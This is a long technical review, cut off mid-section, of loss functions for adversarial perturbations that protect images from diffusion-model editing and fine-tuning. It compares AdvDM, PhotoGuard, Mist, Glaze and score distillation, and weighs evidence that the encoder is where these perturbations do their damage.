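# Loss functions for adversarial perturbations that disrupt diffusion models

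## How diffusion models edit images and how a perturbation interferes

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by removing noise in many small steps. It can also repaint part of an existing photograph or change it according to a written instruction, and people can fine-tune it on a handful of pictures until it reproduces a person's face or a painter's style. To counter these uses, an image's owner can add a small change δ, called an adversarial perturbation, to the pixels before publishing the image. The owner computes δ so that a diffusion model fails on the result, called the protected image.

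The computation raises or lowers a number called the loss, which depends on the image and on a model that the owner can run. Researchers call this model the surrogate because whoever later misuses the picture may run a different one. The choice of loss affects which part of the model goes wrong, what the failure looks like, how long the computation takes and how visible the perturbation is. Among early methods, AdvDM uses the model's training loss, while PhotoGuard uses a loss computed from the compressed version of the image.

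### From pixels to latent and back

Stable Diffusion, the model behind most of this research, is a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels uses much of its computation on detail people can't see, so they first trained a separate network, the encoder ℰ, to compress the image. The compressed version z₀ = ℰ(x) is called the latent. The encoder divides the image's height and width by the same factor. At a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with a few numbers at each position. A matching decoder turns a latent back into an image in one pass.

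Training mixes noise into these latents. The formula comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who applied it to pixels. For latents it reads

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise of the same shape as the latent and t counts the noising steps. The number ᾱ_t starts near 1 and falls towards 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and the variance β_t of the noise that each step adds rose from 0.0001 to 0.02; ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. On that schedule the image has a weight of about 0.63 and the noise 0.78 at step 300. At step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so almost nothing of it remains.

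A second network, the denoiser ε_θ, receives z_t and t and predicts the noise. Its training minimises

E‖ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε‖²

which is the squared difference between predicted and true noise, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise. This is the training loss (some papers on perturbations call it the semantic loss), and the difference inside the bars is the residual. In a text-to-image model the denoiser also receives the prompt, through cross-attention layers that let each position in the latent draw on the words of the prompt in different proportions. A perturbation method can use the same formula with the roles exchanged. In training the weights θ change and the images stay fixed; in protection θ stays fixed and the image changes.

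To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeats one update:

z_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (z_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) + σ_t · n

Here α_t = 1 − β_t, and n is fresh noise of size σ_t. The update subtracts part of the predicted noise and rescales what remains. After the last step, the decoder produces the image. Each step takes the previous step's output as its input, so an error in the predicted noise can carry into later steps.

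Some newer editors, such as FLUX Kontext, predict a velocity instead of the noise. In *Copying As Defense* (2026), the noisy latent is (1 − σ_t)z + σ_t n, a linear mixture of the clean latent z and the noise n, and the target velocity is n − z. The loss is still the squared error between the prediction and the target.

### The uses that a perturbation is meant to spoil

The simplest way to edit a picture with a diffusion model is to run the process only part of the way. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to an input up to an intermediate time t₀ and then denoises from there. At t₀ = 0 the output is the input, and at t₀ = 1 it is a random sample from the model. In between, more noise makes the output more realistic and less faithful to the input. Meng and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. They started from rough paintings and collages.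 With a text-to-image model, a prompt can also steer the denoising. A perturbation enters this procedure once, through z₀, and the added noise then covers it along with the picture's detail. The perturbation should therefore have less influence on strong edits, which use a higher t₀, than on weak ones.

Inpainting repaints part of an image and keeps the rest. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains that an inpainting denoiser receives the noisy latent, a binary mask, and the source image with the region to repaint blanked out. Only the part of the perturbation in the kept region can reach the model. The editor chooses that region after the owner has published the image, so a perturbation that relies on the background fails if the editor keeps only the face.

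Instruction-based editing takes a picture and a sentence such as "turn him into a cyborg". *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) built such an editor from Stable Diffusion by adding input channels to the denoiser, so that it receives the encoded source image alongside the noisy latent. The model was trained with the usual noise-prediction loss on more than 450,000 generated examples. Because the denoiser receives the source latent at every step, with no noise added, a perturbation in the source image has a more direct route into the edit than it does in SDEdit.

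Personalisation differs in that it involves training. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced textual inversion, which freezes the whole model and learns a single new word vector from three to five pictures by minimising the training loss on them for 5,000 steps. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, changed the model's weights instead. They labelled three to five pictures with a rare identifier and a class name, as in "a [V] dog", and fine-tuned for about 1,000 steps. A second loss term, computed on the original model's own pictures of ordinary dogs, preserves the model's ability to generate other dogs. Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021), originally a method for language models, avoids this by freezing the weights and training small low-rank matrices beside them. Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves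 Protection Against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, put the share of LoRA with DreamBooth on the open-source customisation platform at more than 90 per cent.

### Choosing the perturbation

In all these cases the owner solves a problem of the form

maximise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ η

or minimises L under the same condition. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and its limit η is the budget. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

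Ideally for the owner, L would measure the harm done to the edit. *SPIN* (2026) formulates the problem with L as the discrepancy between the edits of the protected and clean images, while the model's weights stay frozen and δ stays within its bound. These edits include ones made under instructions and random draws that were not used in the optimisation. But an edit takes many denoising steps, each requiring a pass through a large network, and computing a gradient through all of them takes a great deal of computation. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, considered it impossible for their purpose and measured the loss at one randomly chosen step at a time. Most losses in this field are similar substitutes that take less computation than the real objective, and only experiments can show whether lowering or raising them actually ruins the edit.

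Personalisation adds a further difficulty because the model that the owner wants to spoil does not exist until someone fine-tunes it on the protected images. Le and colleagues therefore posed two nested problems. The inner problem trains a model on the perturbed images, and the outer problem chooses the perturbations so that this model reconstructs the clean images badly. Every change to δ also changes the trained model, so practical methods only approximate the solution.

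The usual solver is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied on image classifiers. One step that raises the loss is

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + a · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

The gradient ∇L has one entry for each pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether increasing or decreasing that value would raise the loss. The step uses only this sign and moves the value by a fixed amount a in that direction. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. To lower the loss, one replaces the plus with a minus.

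With a budget of 8, a pixel value that starts at 100 can move between 92 and 108. If the step is 1 and the gradient at this pixel is positive, the first step gives 101, whether the gradient is 0.0003 or 30. Seven more steps in the same direction bring the value to 108. A ninth would give 109, which is clipped back to 108. If the sign of the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 107. Such reversals are common with diffusion losses because each step usually draws a new t and new noise. The algorithm of Zheng and colleagues also clips values to between 0 and 255, so a pixel that starts at 250 stops at 255, although the budget alone would allow 258. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 pixel values, and PGD updates all of them at once.

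Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations with very similar losses. This is some evidence that the choice of loss matters more than where the search starts. However, they tested classifiers on small images, and the results may be less consistent for a loss that changes at random from step to step.

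### Three choices in every loss

A loss compares a quantity inside the model with a reference, using some distance. The training loss is the squared error between the predicted noise and the true noise. An encoder loss, which some papers call the textural loss, uses only the latent and usually compares it with the latent of another image. The choice of quantity largely determines how much computation the loss needs, because the gradient of an encoder loss passes back through the encoder alone, while the exact gradient of the training loss also passes through the denoiser.

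The second choice usually determines whether the owner raises or lowers the loss. An untargeted loss measures the distance between the model's output and the correct one, and the owner raises it. With a targeted loss, the owner picks a wrong output and lowers the distance to it. In at least one exception, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* that lowering the training loss also spoils edits, by blurring them.

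Different distance measures can rate the same change differently. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a squared error of 25, but their cosine similarity, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), is 1, the highest possible value, because they point the same way and cosine ignores length. A perturbation that only doubles the predicted noise therefore scores well on squared error but achieves nothing by cosine. A projection measures how far a vector extends along one chosen direction, so the projection of (6, 8) onto the first axis is 6, and the 8 doesn't count. *DiE-VL* (2026) applies cosine outside the denoiser, to editors that pass the picture and the instruction through a vision-language model. It lowers the similarity between that model's hidden vectors for the protected and the original image.

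The same scheme applies to the newer editors. *DeContext as Defense* (2025) and *Copying As Defense* both test a baseline named Diff-PGD, which raises the velocity error. In *Copying As Defense*'s version, the editor first produces a clean edit of the original picture. The method encodes this edit, adds noise, and has the editor predict the velocity with the protected image as its source input. The error is again the squared error, here between the predicted velocity and the velocity that belongs to the clean edit.

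| Family | Quantity measured | Compared with | Distance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Predicted noise or velocity | True noise or velocity | Squared error | Usually raise |
| Encoder loss | Latent | Latent of a target image | Squared error | Lower |
| Score distillation | Predicted noise | True noise | Squared error, with an approximate gradient that skips the denoiser's derivative | Raise or lower |
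| Cosine loss | Predicted noise, or hidden vectors in *DiE-VL* | A reference vector, such as the original image's | Cosine | Usually lower the similarity |
| Targeted loss (Zheng and colleagues) | Predicted noise | A fixed pattern | Squared error | Lower |
| Projection loss | Predicted noise or residual | A chosen direction | Projection | Depends on the direction |
| Attention loss | Attention weights in the denoiser | A chosen level or pattern | Varies | Varies |
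| Early-step loss (Choi and colleagues) | First predicted noise | Zero | Squared length | Raise |
| Predicted-edit loss (*SPIN*) | Clean latent, estimated from an intermediate step | Edit of the original image | Varies | Raise |

### Measuring the protected image and the edit

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM) are common measures of how close two images are. PSNR is 10·log₁₀(255²/MSE) decibels, where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixel values, and a higher PSNR means the images are closer. The perturbation budget limits how much each pixel value can change, so it also sets a minimum PSNR, which is about 30 dB for a budget of 8 levels and about 24 dB for a budget of 16. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows, and identical images score 1.

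Both miss things that people notice. Blur, the standard example, changes a picture's look a great deal but its pixel values rather little. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) proposed LPIPS, which passes both images through a trained network, normalises the features at each layer, and adds up their weighted squared differences, so a lower score means the images are closer. In the paper's tests, people judged which of two distorted patches was nearer to an original. SSIM agreed with these judgements 63.1 per cent of the time and features from ordinary image classifiers 67 to 69 per cent, while the score for a human was 73.9 per cent. The gain over SSIM is moderate, and the patches were only 64 × 64 pixels. All three measures concern imperceptibility (how hard the change is to see) rather than naturalness (how well the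 protected image passes for an ordinary picture).

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images rather than two individual images. It summarises each set by the mean and covariance of its features in a classifier network and measures the distance between these summaries. The result depends on which images are used as the reference set. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for their model against the training images and 5.24 against the test images, so FID values from two papers are comparable only if the reference images match.

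Le and colleagues used two more measures for faces in pictures from personalised models. The face detection failure rate (FDFR) is the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds no face. Identity score matching (ISM) compares the face in a generated picture with the average of the person's clean pictures, in the feature space of a face-recognition network. Le and colleagues call ISM a cosine distance, but it is a similarity, since they treat a low value as a poor match. *Privacy Protection Against Personalized Text-to-Image Synthesis via Cross-image Consistency Constraints* (2025) defines ISM as a similarity and assigns zero to pictures without a detectable face. Averages that include those zeros are lower than averages over detected faces only.

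The protected image should stay close to the original, so the owner wants it to have high PSNR and SSIM and low LPIPS. The edit of the protected image should end up far from the clean edit, so low PSNR and SSIM and high LPIPS are better there. Choi and colleagues report a PSNR of 12.60 for their method and 12.87 for PhotoGuard, and the lower figure is better because it describes edits. Le and colleagues measured both image quality and disruption at several budgets. At a budget of 0.01 on their scale for pixel values, the protected faces had a PSNR of 48.74 dB and the fine-tuned model was barely affected, with an FDFR of 0.08 against 0.07 without protection. At 0.05, PSNR was 34.56 dB and FDFR 0.63. At 0.15, FDFR reached 0.80, but PSNR had fallen to 25.97 dB and LPIPS had risen from 0.01 to 0.50. A loss that looks stronger than another may therefore only have distorted the protected image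 more.

Distance from the clean edit is also an imperfect sign that an edit has failed, because an edit can differ a lot from the clean one and still give the user what they asked for. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) compared edits of protected and unprotected images and found that in most cases the edits of protected images followed the text prompt more closely.

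## Raising the training loss, and why the encoder gives way first

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvDM, which perturbs an image to raise the diffusion model's training loss, so that the model predicts noise badly on it. PhotoGuard appeared in the same month, and its less compute-intensive version only shifts the image's latent. The two losses are defined very differently, but later experiments suggest that both disrupt the model mainly through the encoder.

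### AdvDM

A diffusion model implicitly assigns a density p_θ(x) to every picture x, high for pictures like its training data and low for others. Liang and colleagues define the best perturbation δ as the one within the budget that makes p_θ(x + δ) as small as possible. For example, if someone runs textual inversion on pictures far outside what the model can generate, the search for a word vector should end at a useless one.

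The density itself is out of reach, because it is an integral over all the sequences of noisy images that could end in x. Training faces the same obstacle and works with an upper bound instead:

−log p_θ(x) ≤ L_DM(x)

Up to a constant and some weights on the different steps, L_DM is the training loss. AdvDM raises it:

maximise E‖ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε‖² over δ, where z_t = √ᾱ_t · ℰ(x + δ) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

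L_DM is an upper bound on −log p_θ(x), so a low L_DM guarantees a reasonably probable picture. Raising L_DM, as AdvDM does, does not guarantee an improbable one, because −log p_θ(x) can stay low while the bound rises. The derivation therefore motivates the loss, but the evidence for AdvDM comes from its experiments.

AdvDM runs PGD, drawing one random t and one random ε at each step. The default is 40 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255. In one test, Liang and colleagues protected 100 photographs of aeroplanes, ran textual inversion on them in groups of five, and generated new pictures with the learned words. FID was 55 without protection and 186 with AdvDM. A variant without the repeated draws reached 164. A perturbation computed against an ordinary image classifier reached only 57, so adversarial noise made for another network gives little protection.

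Increasing the number of steps from ten to 1,000 raised the FID from 123 to 212, but it also raised the time per picture from 1.8 to 167 seconds. Ten steps of 1/255 could already move a pixel value to the edge of the budget, so the later gain probably comes largely from better-chosen signs rather than a larger perturbation. A budget of 2/255 had no effect on FID, while 4/255 raised it to 117 and 32/255 raised it to 240.

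### The gradient, factor by factor

For a single draw, write r = ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε for the residual. The chain rule then gives

∇_x‖r‖² = 2√ᾱ_t · J_ℰᵀ · J_θᵀ · r

Here J_θ is the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to z_t, and J_ℰ is the encoder's Jacobian, the derivatives of the latent with respect to the pixels. Read from right to left, the product starts with r, the error in the predicted noise. J_θᵀ converts r into a direction in the latent, and J_ℰᵀ converts that direction into changes to the pixels. For a 512 × 512 picture, Stable Diffusion's latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so r and the latent direction each have 16,384 entries, and J_ℰᵀ maps the latent direction to 786,432 pixel values.

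Backpropagation computes the products layer by layer without writing these matrices out, but it must keep the denoiser's intermediate results in memory. Xue and colleagues measured about 16 GB and 65 seconds per picture for AdvDM, compared with 8 GB and 30 seconds for PhotoGuard's encoder loss, whose gradient does not contain J_θ.

The factor 2√ᾱ_t is always positive, so with one draw per PGD step, the sign function removes it. A draw from a late diffusion timestep, where almost nothing of the picture remains in z_t, therefore moves the pixels as far as a draw from an early one.

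### Aiming at the latent

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed the loss that the literature usually means by PhotoGuard:

minimise ‖ℰ(x + δ) − z_target‖² over δ

The target z_target can be the latent of a plain grey image. If the optimisation succeeds, a person sees the original photograph, while the denoiser receives something close to the latent of a grey square. The loss contains no t or ε, so every step optimises the same function. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), this line of work concentrated on latent models because backpropagating through a whole editing model is so computationally demanding.

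Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals and measured a PSNR of 14.9 dB and an SSIM of 0.58. Uniform random noise of the same strength gave 19.2 dB and 0.75. The encoder loss therefore disrupts edits clearly more than noise does, though the 19 dB baseline means that any perturbation changes an edit a good deal. The prompt still influenced the edits of protected photographs. Asked to turn a picture of two men at a tennis match into a wedding photograph, the model still put the men in wedding suits, with visible artefacts around them. A more computationally demanding version of PhotoGuard, which optimises through the diffusion process itself, removed the suits as well.

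*Glaze* (2023) uses a similar loss for a narrower purpose, to stop people from fine-tuning a model on an artist's style. A grey target wastes budget on this task, since it also shifts the objects and the layout, which the artist has no need to hide. Glaze therefore builds a separate target for each artwork. A style-transfer model Ω repaints the artwork x in another style T, for instance as an oil painting by Van Gogh, and the perturbation moves the features of x towards those of the repainted copy:

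minimise ‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Φ is an image feature extractor of the kind used in text-to-image models. The second term stays at zero until the visible change, measured by LPIPS, exceeds the limit p, and then grows in proportion to the excess. Since the copy shows the same scene, most of the remaining difference in features should concern style. The program picks T at random from candidate styles whose distance from the artist's own is between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Over 93 per cent of the artists surveyed judged that the method protected their style. *Glaze* also reports that these features are much harder to shift than those of a face-recognition network, because a model that has to reconstruct images retains more of their content. An encoder may therefore be harder to disrupt than a classifier, even if it is the weakest part of a diffusion model.

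### Mist and the choice of target

Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, put the two losses together:

maximise w · E‖ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε‖² − ‖ℰ(y) − ℰ(x + δ)‖ over δ

where y is the target image and w a weight, 10,000 by default. Every step draws a new t and ε for the first term and recomputes the second alongside it. They tested each loss alone and the combination on paintings by Van Gogh, with 100 steps and a budget of 17/255. They also cropped 64 pixels from each side of the protected paintings and resized them, as someone collecting pictures for fine-tuning might. The table gives the FID between the generated pictures and the source paintings, and a higher value means better protection.

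| Loss | Textual inversion | Textual inversion, cropped | DreamBooth | DreamBooth, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 238 | 281 | 274 | 280 |
| Encoder loss | 419 | 303 | 393 | 354 |
| Both, w = 10,000 | 371 | 278 | 445 | 340 |
| Training loss | 466 | 351 | 376 | 267 |

The training loss did best against textual inversion and worst against DreamBooth, where cropping removed its effect entirely. Liang and Wu attribute this to what each procedure changes. Textual inversion leaves the denoiser's weights alone, so a perturbation computed against those weights still works. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser but keeps the encoder frozen, which favours the encoder loss. When the two losses were combined, the FID against textual inversion did not vary steadily with the weight w: it was 454 at w = 1,000, 371 at 10,000 and 416 at 100,000. Liang and Wu suspect that the two terms partly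 work against each other. With 50 generated pictures per condition, some of the variation may also be chance.

The target image made a large difference. In a DreamBooth test with the encoder loss alone, a black target gave an FID of 326, a photograph of sculpture 380, a dense pattern of the word "MIST" 393, and a photograph of a building 498. Cropping changed the order, with the "MIST" pattern at 354 and the building at only 321, against 280 without any perturbation. Liang and Wu recommend targets with strong contrast and sharp edges, and think that repeated patterns survive cropping better. Four targets are too few to establish either rule, but a featureless target did worst in both conditions. PhotoGuard's original grey target is about as featureless as a black one, so a comparison with PhotoGuard depends on which target it was given. Xue and colleagues used the "MIST" pattern.

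### What the failures look like

Perturbations that raise the training loss produce visibly different defects from those that push the image's latent toward a target. Edits of images perturbed with AdvDM come out distorted and garishly coloured, and a DreamBooth model fine-tuned on such images generates pictures with chaotic textures. Edits of images perturbed with PhotoGuard or Mist tend to show the target's pattern, while a model fine-tuned on images perturbed with Glaze generates pictures in the target style or in an incoherent blend of two styles.

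Part of the difference comes from the target and part from the loss. Liang and colleagues also tried an encoder loss without a target, which moves the latent as far as possible from the original. This loss has no useful gradient at δ = 0, where the distance is zero, so they started from a random perturbation. In the aeroplane test, the encoder loss reached an FID of 175, close to AdvDM's 186, and a slightly better precision (the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones). It left recognisable aeroplanes against a noisy background, whereas AdvDM changed the aeroplanes' shapes and colours. The denoiser's gradient therefore seems to have some effect, but the similar scores suggest that it adds less than one would expect.

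### The evidence for the encoder

Xue and colleagues put pixels and latents on a common scale and compared the largest change in each under AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, using anime, artworks, landscapes and portraits. The latent change could be ten times the pixel change. This is unsurprising for PhotoGuard, which is designed solely to move the latent. The result for AdvDM is more informative because its loss rewards only errors in the predicted noise, so the attack could have made only a small change to the latent that happened to confuse the denoiser.

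The encoder amplifies perturbations partly because it compresses 48 pixel values into each latent number. Suppose a latent number were just the sum of 48 pixel values, some with a minus sign. Random changes of size η would mostly cancel, typically shifting the sum by about √48 η ≈ 7η, while changes with well-chosen signs would shift it by 48η. A real encoder is nonlinear and each latent number depends on a wider area, but chosen signs have the same kind of advantage there. A fair test should therefore compare a perturbation with random noise of the same budget, which Xue and colleagues' ratio does not do. *CAT* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for nine protection methods at 16/255. With every method, the protected faces had latents further from the clean ones than the noisy faces did.

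A large change in the latent matters only if it shows in the edited image. Xue and colleagues encoded protected images and decoded them without any denoising. The decoded images already had the faults seen in the corresponding edits, either AdvDM's distorted colours or the target pattern of PhotoGuard and Mist. This fits their account, but the test is less informative when the edit is weak. At the SDEdit strengths of 0.2 and 0.3 used in many of their examples, much of the latent survives the added noise, so the edit would resemble the decoded latent almost regardless of what the denoiser did.

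They then removed the encoder from the attack. PGD changed the latent directly to raise the same training loss, with a budget nearly ten times the usual pixel budget. The predicted noise remained reasonable. In further runs with still larger budgets, SDEdit returned pictures that resembled the altered latent and did not break down.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, repeated this kind of attack on fine-tuning. They adapted the Anti-DreamBooth algorithm to perturb latents instead of pixels, and fed the perturbed latents straight into DreamBooth. When decoded, these latents showed an odd change of style, and the fine-tuned model generated pictures in the same style with hardly any further damage. Peng and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model learns the distorted latents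 it is given. They fine-tuned a model on a single protected image until it had memorised the image, and checked how closely the model's output matched the distorted latent. For all nine methods, and with both DreamBooth and LoRA, the match was about as good as for clean or merely noisy images.

Peng and colleagues also added small LoRA adapters to the encoder and decoder, and trained them so that protected images would come through encoding and decoding intact. Models fine-tuned with the adapted encoder learned from protected images far better than with the original encoder. I think this is the closest any experiment here comes to a causal test, because repairing the autoencoder removed much of the protection.

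The finding also exposes a weakness, because a perturbation that works through one encoder may fail on models that use a different one. *MIRAGE* found that even perturbations regularised to transfer between models had no effect on commercial editors available only through an API.

Attacking diffusion models that work directly on pixels, and so have no encoder, is another way to check the encoder's role. Xue and colleagues attacked one with 100 steps and a budget of 16/255, and failed. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, extended this test to several models and three budgets. At 16/255, raising the training loss increased the FID of edits from 45 to 226 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the pixel-space models it went from 109 to 110 (Guided Diffusion), from 186 to 188 (the first stage of DeepFloyd IF) and from 85 to 86 (its second stage). The most useful comparison is between Guided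 Diffusion and DiT, a latent model whose denoiser is a transformer. Both learned from the ImageNet photographs, yet DiT's FID rose from 131 to 220, so the training data cannot explain the difference. The denoiser's architecture does not explain it either, because Stable Diffusion, whose denoiser is a U-Net, is also vulnerable.

Xue and Chen attribute the pixel models' resistance to their training on all amounts of noise. A rough calculation shows how small the owner's change is compared with that noise. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a change of 16 levels is about 0.125. At step 300 of Ho and colleagues' schedule, the picture is multiplied by 0.63, which reduces the change to about 0.08, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.78. An encoder that magnified the change tenfold would make it about as large as the noise.

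### Does a failed attack show a robust denoiser?

The experiments are good evidence that perturbations against latent diffusion models work mainly by distorting the latent. The stronger claim that the denoiser is robust rests on failed attacks. Most of these attacks used the same squared error and the same optimiser, so they may have failed because the denoiser is robust, because the loss was unsuitable, or because the optimiser missed perturbations that would have worked.

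When PGD perturbs the latent directly to raise the training loss, moving z₀ to z₀ + δ_z doesn't change the denoiser's target, because the noise in the mixture is still ε. If the new latent still corresponds to a plausible picture, a good denoiser will predict ε correctly and the loss will stay low, even though the picture has changed. The attack can raise the loss only by finding latents on which the denoiser performs badly. A low loss after such an attack is therefore weak evidence about whether some other change to the latent would ruin an edit.

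The search is also crude, because PGD with one draw of t and ε per step uses only the sign of each gradient. Suppose that three draws give gradients of 0.9, −0.5 and −0.3 for one latent value. Their average is positive, so the value should go up, but PGD moves it up once and down twice, leaving it one step lower than it began. Averaging several draws before taking the sign would avoid this, but it would need more passes through the denoiser. Gradients from different draws may also cancel one another. But AdvDM uses the same crude search and succeeds on pixels, so the search alone cannot explain why the attack fails once the encoder is gone. At the least, attacking through the encoder is so much easier that even a poor search succeeds.

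A different loss gives a different picture of the denoiser. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) compares attacks on one module at a time. For a module m with output f_m, the attack maximises

‖f_m(x, p) − f_m(x + δ, p)‖

where p is the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 15 steps, the attack on the encoder left a PSNR of 15.6 dB between the edits of perturbed and original pictures, no better than Gaussian noise at 15.5. The attack on the residual blocks inside the denoiser brought it down to 11.8 dB, and SSIM fell to 0.08, against 0.23 for the encoder attack. On InstructPix2Pix the order by PSNR was the reverse, 9.9 dB for the encoding stage and 11.9 for the denoiser, perhaps because no added noise covers the source latent there.

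These results don't contradict Xue and colleagues outright. The perturbation still starts in the pixels and passes through the encoder, which may supply the amplification in both cases. But optimizing a loss on the denoiser's features apparently moves the latent in directions that hurt the edit more than those that merely take it furthest from its starting point. The encoder loss in this comparison also had no target image and only 15 steps, and a well-chosen target might have narrowed the gap.

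Yang and colleagues found a possible reason why the denoiser's output is a poor place to measure the damage. They attacked a pixel-space model and compared its activations on clean and perturbed pictures, block by block. The differences were small in the first half of the network and large in the middle of the second half. The differences then shrank before the output, perhaps because shortcut connections bring in nearly undisturbed features from the early layers. A loss on the output therefore misses a disturbance inside the network, and a loss on internal features has since disrupted pixel-space models too. However, Xue and Chen also tried an end-to-end attack on pixel-space models, and it failed like the rest. The evidence shows that the denoiser resists the training loss well, but not that it resists every loss.

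### Targets out of reach and gradients that disagree

*RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses why some losses are hard to optimise. The setting is not a person protecting a photograph but a company that sells access to a text-to-image model and a competitor that trains a copy on the model's outputs, a practice known as distillation. Optimising a separate perturbation for each output with PhotoGuard's loss would take about two minutes per picture, too long for an online service. The company instead fine-tunes its decoder once, and every picture the decoder produces afterwards carries a perturbation. A single change Δθ to the decoder's weights has to work for all outputs while keeping each one visually close to the original.

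For small changes, the latent of output i, as the competitor's encoder would compute it, shifts by about A_iΔθ, where A_i is a fixed matrix. A loss with a target asks this shift to equal d_i, the displacement from the clean latent to the target:

minimise (1/N) Σ‖A_iΔθ − d_i‖² over Δθ

A single Δθ may not be able to move the latents of many pictures to their separate targets. For example, with two pictures, one adjustable weight, and A₁ = A₂ = 1, both latents always shift by the same amount Δ. If the targets require shifts of +1 and −1, the loss is ½[(Δ − 1)² + (Δ + 1)²] = Δ² + 1, which is smallest at Δ = 0, so the best solution is to leave the weight unchanged. A loss that only rewards distance from the clean latent, −(1/N) Σ‖A_iΔθ‖², becomes −Δ² in this example, so a shift in either direction improves it.

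Raising the training loss requires no target, but a single Δθ must raise the error over about 1,000 timesteps and unlimited draws of noise. Wang and colleagues argue that the gradients from different draws may not align, and describe the useful updates as the intersection of the sets that work for each draw. This condition is stricter than their formula, which averages over draws, so an update could score well under the formula by working very well on some draws and doing nothing on others. They acknowledge this and count it as a further fault, since such an update would leave most outputs unprotected.

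Their measurements agree with the analysis. At the same visual budget, the mean squared change in the latent was 31 with AdvDM's loss, 38 with PhotoGuard's and 42 with Glaze's, but 115 when they simply maximised the distance from the clean latent. However, the loss from Nightshade, a targeted data-poisoning method, altered the pictures more than maximising that distance did, as measured by squared error and colour difference after encoding and decoding, even though it changed the latent by only 63. The decoder seems to smooth away part of a latent shift, so a tenfold change like the one Xue and colleagues measured does not by itself show that an edit will fail. Wang and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards colour differences in the decoded picture.

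Only part of this carries over to a single protected photograph. The owner can adjust 786,432 pixel values to move 16,384 latent numbers, and no other picture has to share the change, so the budget is more likely to keep the owner from reaching a target than any conflict between pictures. The disagreement between draws carries over better, because one δ still has to work for every timestep and noise sample that an editor might use. The owner therefore has reason to doubt that the denoiser's exact gradient is worth computing. Xue and colleagues drop J_θ from the product in their score-distillation loss.

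## Score distillation, and lowering the loss instead of raising it

If the encoder is the weak point, an owner may be able to skip computing the denoiser's gradient. Xue and colleagues borrowed a way to do this from research on 3D modelling. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) builds three-dimensional objects from text descriptions using only an image model. It renders the object from a random angle, adds noise to the rendering, predicts that noise with a frozen diffusion model, and uses the error to adjust the object. After many updates, the renderings resemble pictures that the model might have generated. Poole and colleagues called this method score distillation sampling (SDS). Xue and colleagues applied its gradient to the pixels of a picture, first to raise the training loss, as AdvDM does, and then to lower it.

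### Leaving out the denoiser's Jacobian

For a single draw of t and ε, score distillation takes the exact gradient of the training loss, 2√ᾱ_t · J_ℰᵀ · J_θᵀ · r, replaces the denoiser's Jacobian J_θ with the identity matrix and drops the factor 2:

g = √ᾱ_t · J_ℰᵀ · r

The replacement is possible because the residual r has the same shape as the latent, so r can serve as a direction in the latent. The published versions also multiply g by a positive weight that depends on t, but the sign function in PGD removes this weight.

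Poole and colleagues had first tried to lower the exact training loss. The results were not realistic pictures, even when they optimised the pixels directly with no 3D object involved. They attributed the difficulty to J_θ, which behaves badly at low noise. The reason is that the predicted noise is proportional to a slope:

ε_θ(z_t, t) ≈ −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p_t(z_t)

Here p_t is the distribution of noisy latents at step t, and the score is the gradient of log p_t. J_θ is the derivative of the score, so it measures the curvature of log p_t, which can differ greatly between directions.

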